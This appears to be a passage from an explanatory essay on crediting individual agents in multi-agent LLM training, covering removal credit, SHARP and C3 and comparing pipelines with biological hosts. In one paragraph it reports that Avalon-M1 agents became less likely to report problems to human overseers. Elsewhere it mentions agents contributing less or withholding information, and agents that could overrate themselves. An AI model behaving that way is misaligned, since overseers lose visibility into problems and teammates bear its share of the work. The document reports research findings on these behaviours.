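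In the main experiment, removal credit did better than the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and several mathematics tests. On MATH500 it did better with all four models, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 problems. On one smaller test, a model scored 45% with removal credit and 57.5% with the shared reward. With a different training algorithm, Olmo 3 7B also did worse on MATH500 with removal credit, scoring 84.4% instead of 87.0%. Removal credit used more computation in these experiments, which may partly explain its small advantage.

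*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for crediting a planner and the workers it assigns tasks to. SHARP's full name includes "Shapley," but it uses removal credit rather than the exact Shapley calculation, which the paper describes as intractable. It masks one worker's part of a run and compares the resulting score with the original. The planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' positive credits. SHARP also rewards valid use of tools.

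SHARP averaged 32.6 across four benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best system trained without separate credit. On one benchmark, crediting only the planner or only the workers added at most one point to the baseline score of 47.0, while crediting both raised the score to 50.8.

After training with SHARP, about 13% of workers had positive credit and 4% had negative credit. Removing any one of the other roughly 83% made no measurable difference, and the paper suggests that much of the work in these systems may be redundant. But many of those workers may not have been idle. If two workers find the same fact, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both receive zero credit, as in the example where either agent could succeed alone.

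C3 produced the largest gain. Its two-agent team scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a team trained on a shared score, averaged over five training runs of each. On GSM8K, an easier test, both scored 93.4%. These teams could write only 512 tokens (short pieces of text) in each response. Another comparison used a limit of 2,048 tokens, a different set of tests and one training run for each method. There, C3 raised the average score by 2.3 points and a critic-based method raised it by 1.2. The large gain on MATH500 may therefore depend on the short limit or the choice of tests.

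C3 also generates fewer messages than the number of reruns suggests, because it reuses everything before the message under test. In training, it sampled two messages from the first agent and four replies to each, or 10 messages in total. Eight separate runs of the same pair would require 16.

Developers can also combine shared and separate rewards. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), each agent receives a weighted team reward plus a reward for its own role. For a team that writes and tests software, the team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the finished program passes. This method needs no removal runs, but the developer has to know what good work looks like in each role. The pipeline can also reward an agent for doing its own job well even when that does not help the team.

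### When a rerun gives the wrong credit

Removing an agent also changes what the others read. If the developer deletes the retriever's message from the museum pipeline, the writer might guess a price from memory or refuse to answer. The retriever's credit then depends partly on how the writer handles a blank message, which it may never receive in normal use. Chen and colleagues show that more reruns cannot remove this bias. The developer can avoid it by replacing the message with another that the retriever might plausibly have written, but this only measures whether the message was better than the retriever's usual ones. An agent whose messages are all equally useless, or all equally good, gets no credit for any of them.

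A different problem is that an agent's credit depends on the agents it works with. A checker may seem worthless when paired with a writer that rarely makes mistakes, but valuable when paired with one that often makes them. Its removal credit is correct for the team in which the developer measured it, but may not apply after either agent changes. Training changes agents continually, so the developer has to keep measuring their credit.

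Random variation need not bias the credit if the developer samples it afresh in each run, but it requires more reruns. A rerun is less trustworthy when something that affects the result is missing from the log and the developer cannot recreate it. The museum may have updated its website since the original run, or an agent may have sent an email that nobody can take back. The rerun then starts from a different situation, which may account for part of any change in the score.

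### How operators differ from hosts

Zarov and colleagues compare the weights their agents share to a gene pool. The fuller comparison below, between pipelines and hosts that sanction their symbionts, is an analogy and not a result of these experiments.

| Host and symbionts | Pipeline | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Operator | An operator can change the reward rule at any time |
| Module, such as one nodule or fig | One run | An operator can log a run and repeat it with one part changed |
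| Strain or foundress | Component, such as an agent | Components do not reproduce during a run |
| Nitrogen or pollination | Score | An operator chooses what to score |
| Resources for the module | Reward in training, or a place in the next version | An operator can give the full reward to every component |

A team reward resembles a module-level sanction because it rewards an idle component when its partner succeeds and penalizes a useful one when its partner fails. Removal credit and the Shapley value are closer to individual-level sanctions, but the operator has to calculate them, whereas a plant cell that receives no nitrogen can die without any calculation.

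Joint scoring weakens the link between work and reward in both nodules and AI teams, but in different ways. Occupants of a nodule divide a limited supply, so each gets only part of the return on its own work, as in the earlier 1/*n* result. A training reward is a number, so the operator can give the full amount to every agent, and Holmström's condition that a group must pay out exactly what it earns does not apply. An agent whose work turns failure into success gets the full benefit, but as the team grows, more of the variation in its reward comes from what the others did.

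Most of these teams also resemble a nodule founded by clones, because their agents are copies of one model with different instructions or information. In ReMA, the reasoning agent was lazy because one model had learned to contribute less in that role, not because a rival strain was spreading at the planner's expense. The agents in *s³* that withheld their numbers were also copies of one another. In a nodule, a gene that makes its bearer help clones can spread through the clones' success. The individual reward gave an agent no credit for its teammates' success, so being identical did not make the agents cooperate.

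Operators can also test contributions in ways that a host cannot, such as repeating a task without one of the models. The two-wasp fig experiment resembled this kind of removal test. On its main tree, a pollinator did about as well when her partner brought no pollen, so a removal test scored by brood size would give neither of two pollinators much credit. The researchers had to arrange many figs to discover this, and a tree cannot repeat one fig without one of its wasps.

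Agents can also assess each other, somewhat like the male cleaner fish that punishes his partner for biting a client. Li and colleagues tested a reward in which the Thinker and Solver rate themselves and each other. The reward depended mainly on whether the answer was correct, and the ratings could adjust it only slightly, which limited what an agent could gain by overrating itself. The results were mixed compared with a shared reward.

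An operator who chooses the score can also leave out something important. As Avalon-M1 trained, its agents continued to refuse almost all harmful actions in safety tests, but in two of three scenarios they became less likely to report problems to human overseers. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because the training never rewarded it, though they did not test that explanation.

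An ineffective strain that thrives in a shared nodule leaves more bacteria in the soil, but an idle agent does not reproduce, however many successful runs it joins. Its reward affects later runs only if the operator uses that reward to train the agent or to decide whether to keep or replace it. If the operator does neither, the agent may waste computing time, but it does not become more common.

An operator who judges only whole pipelines can still spread a poor component. Suppose a pipeline has a writer model that is right 95% of the time and a checker model that approves everything. The pipeline scores 95%, so the operator may copy it, including the checker, to ten other tasks. Running the pipeline on the same questions without the checker would also give 95%, so the checker's removal credit would be zero.
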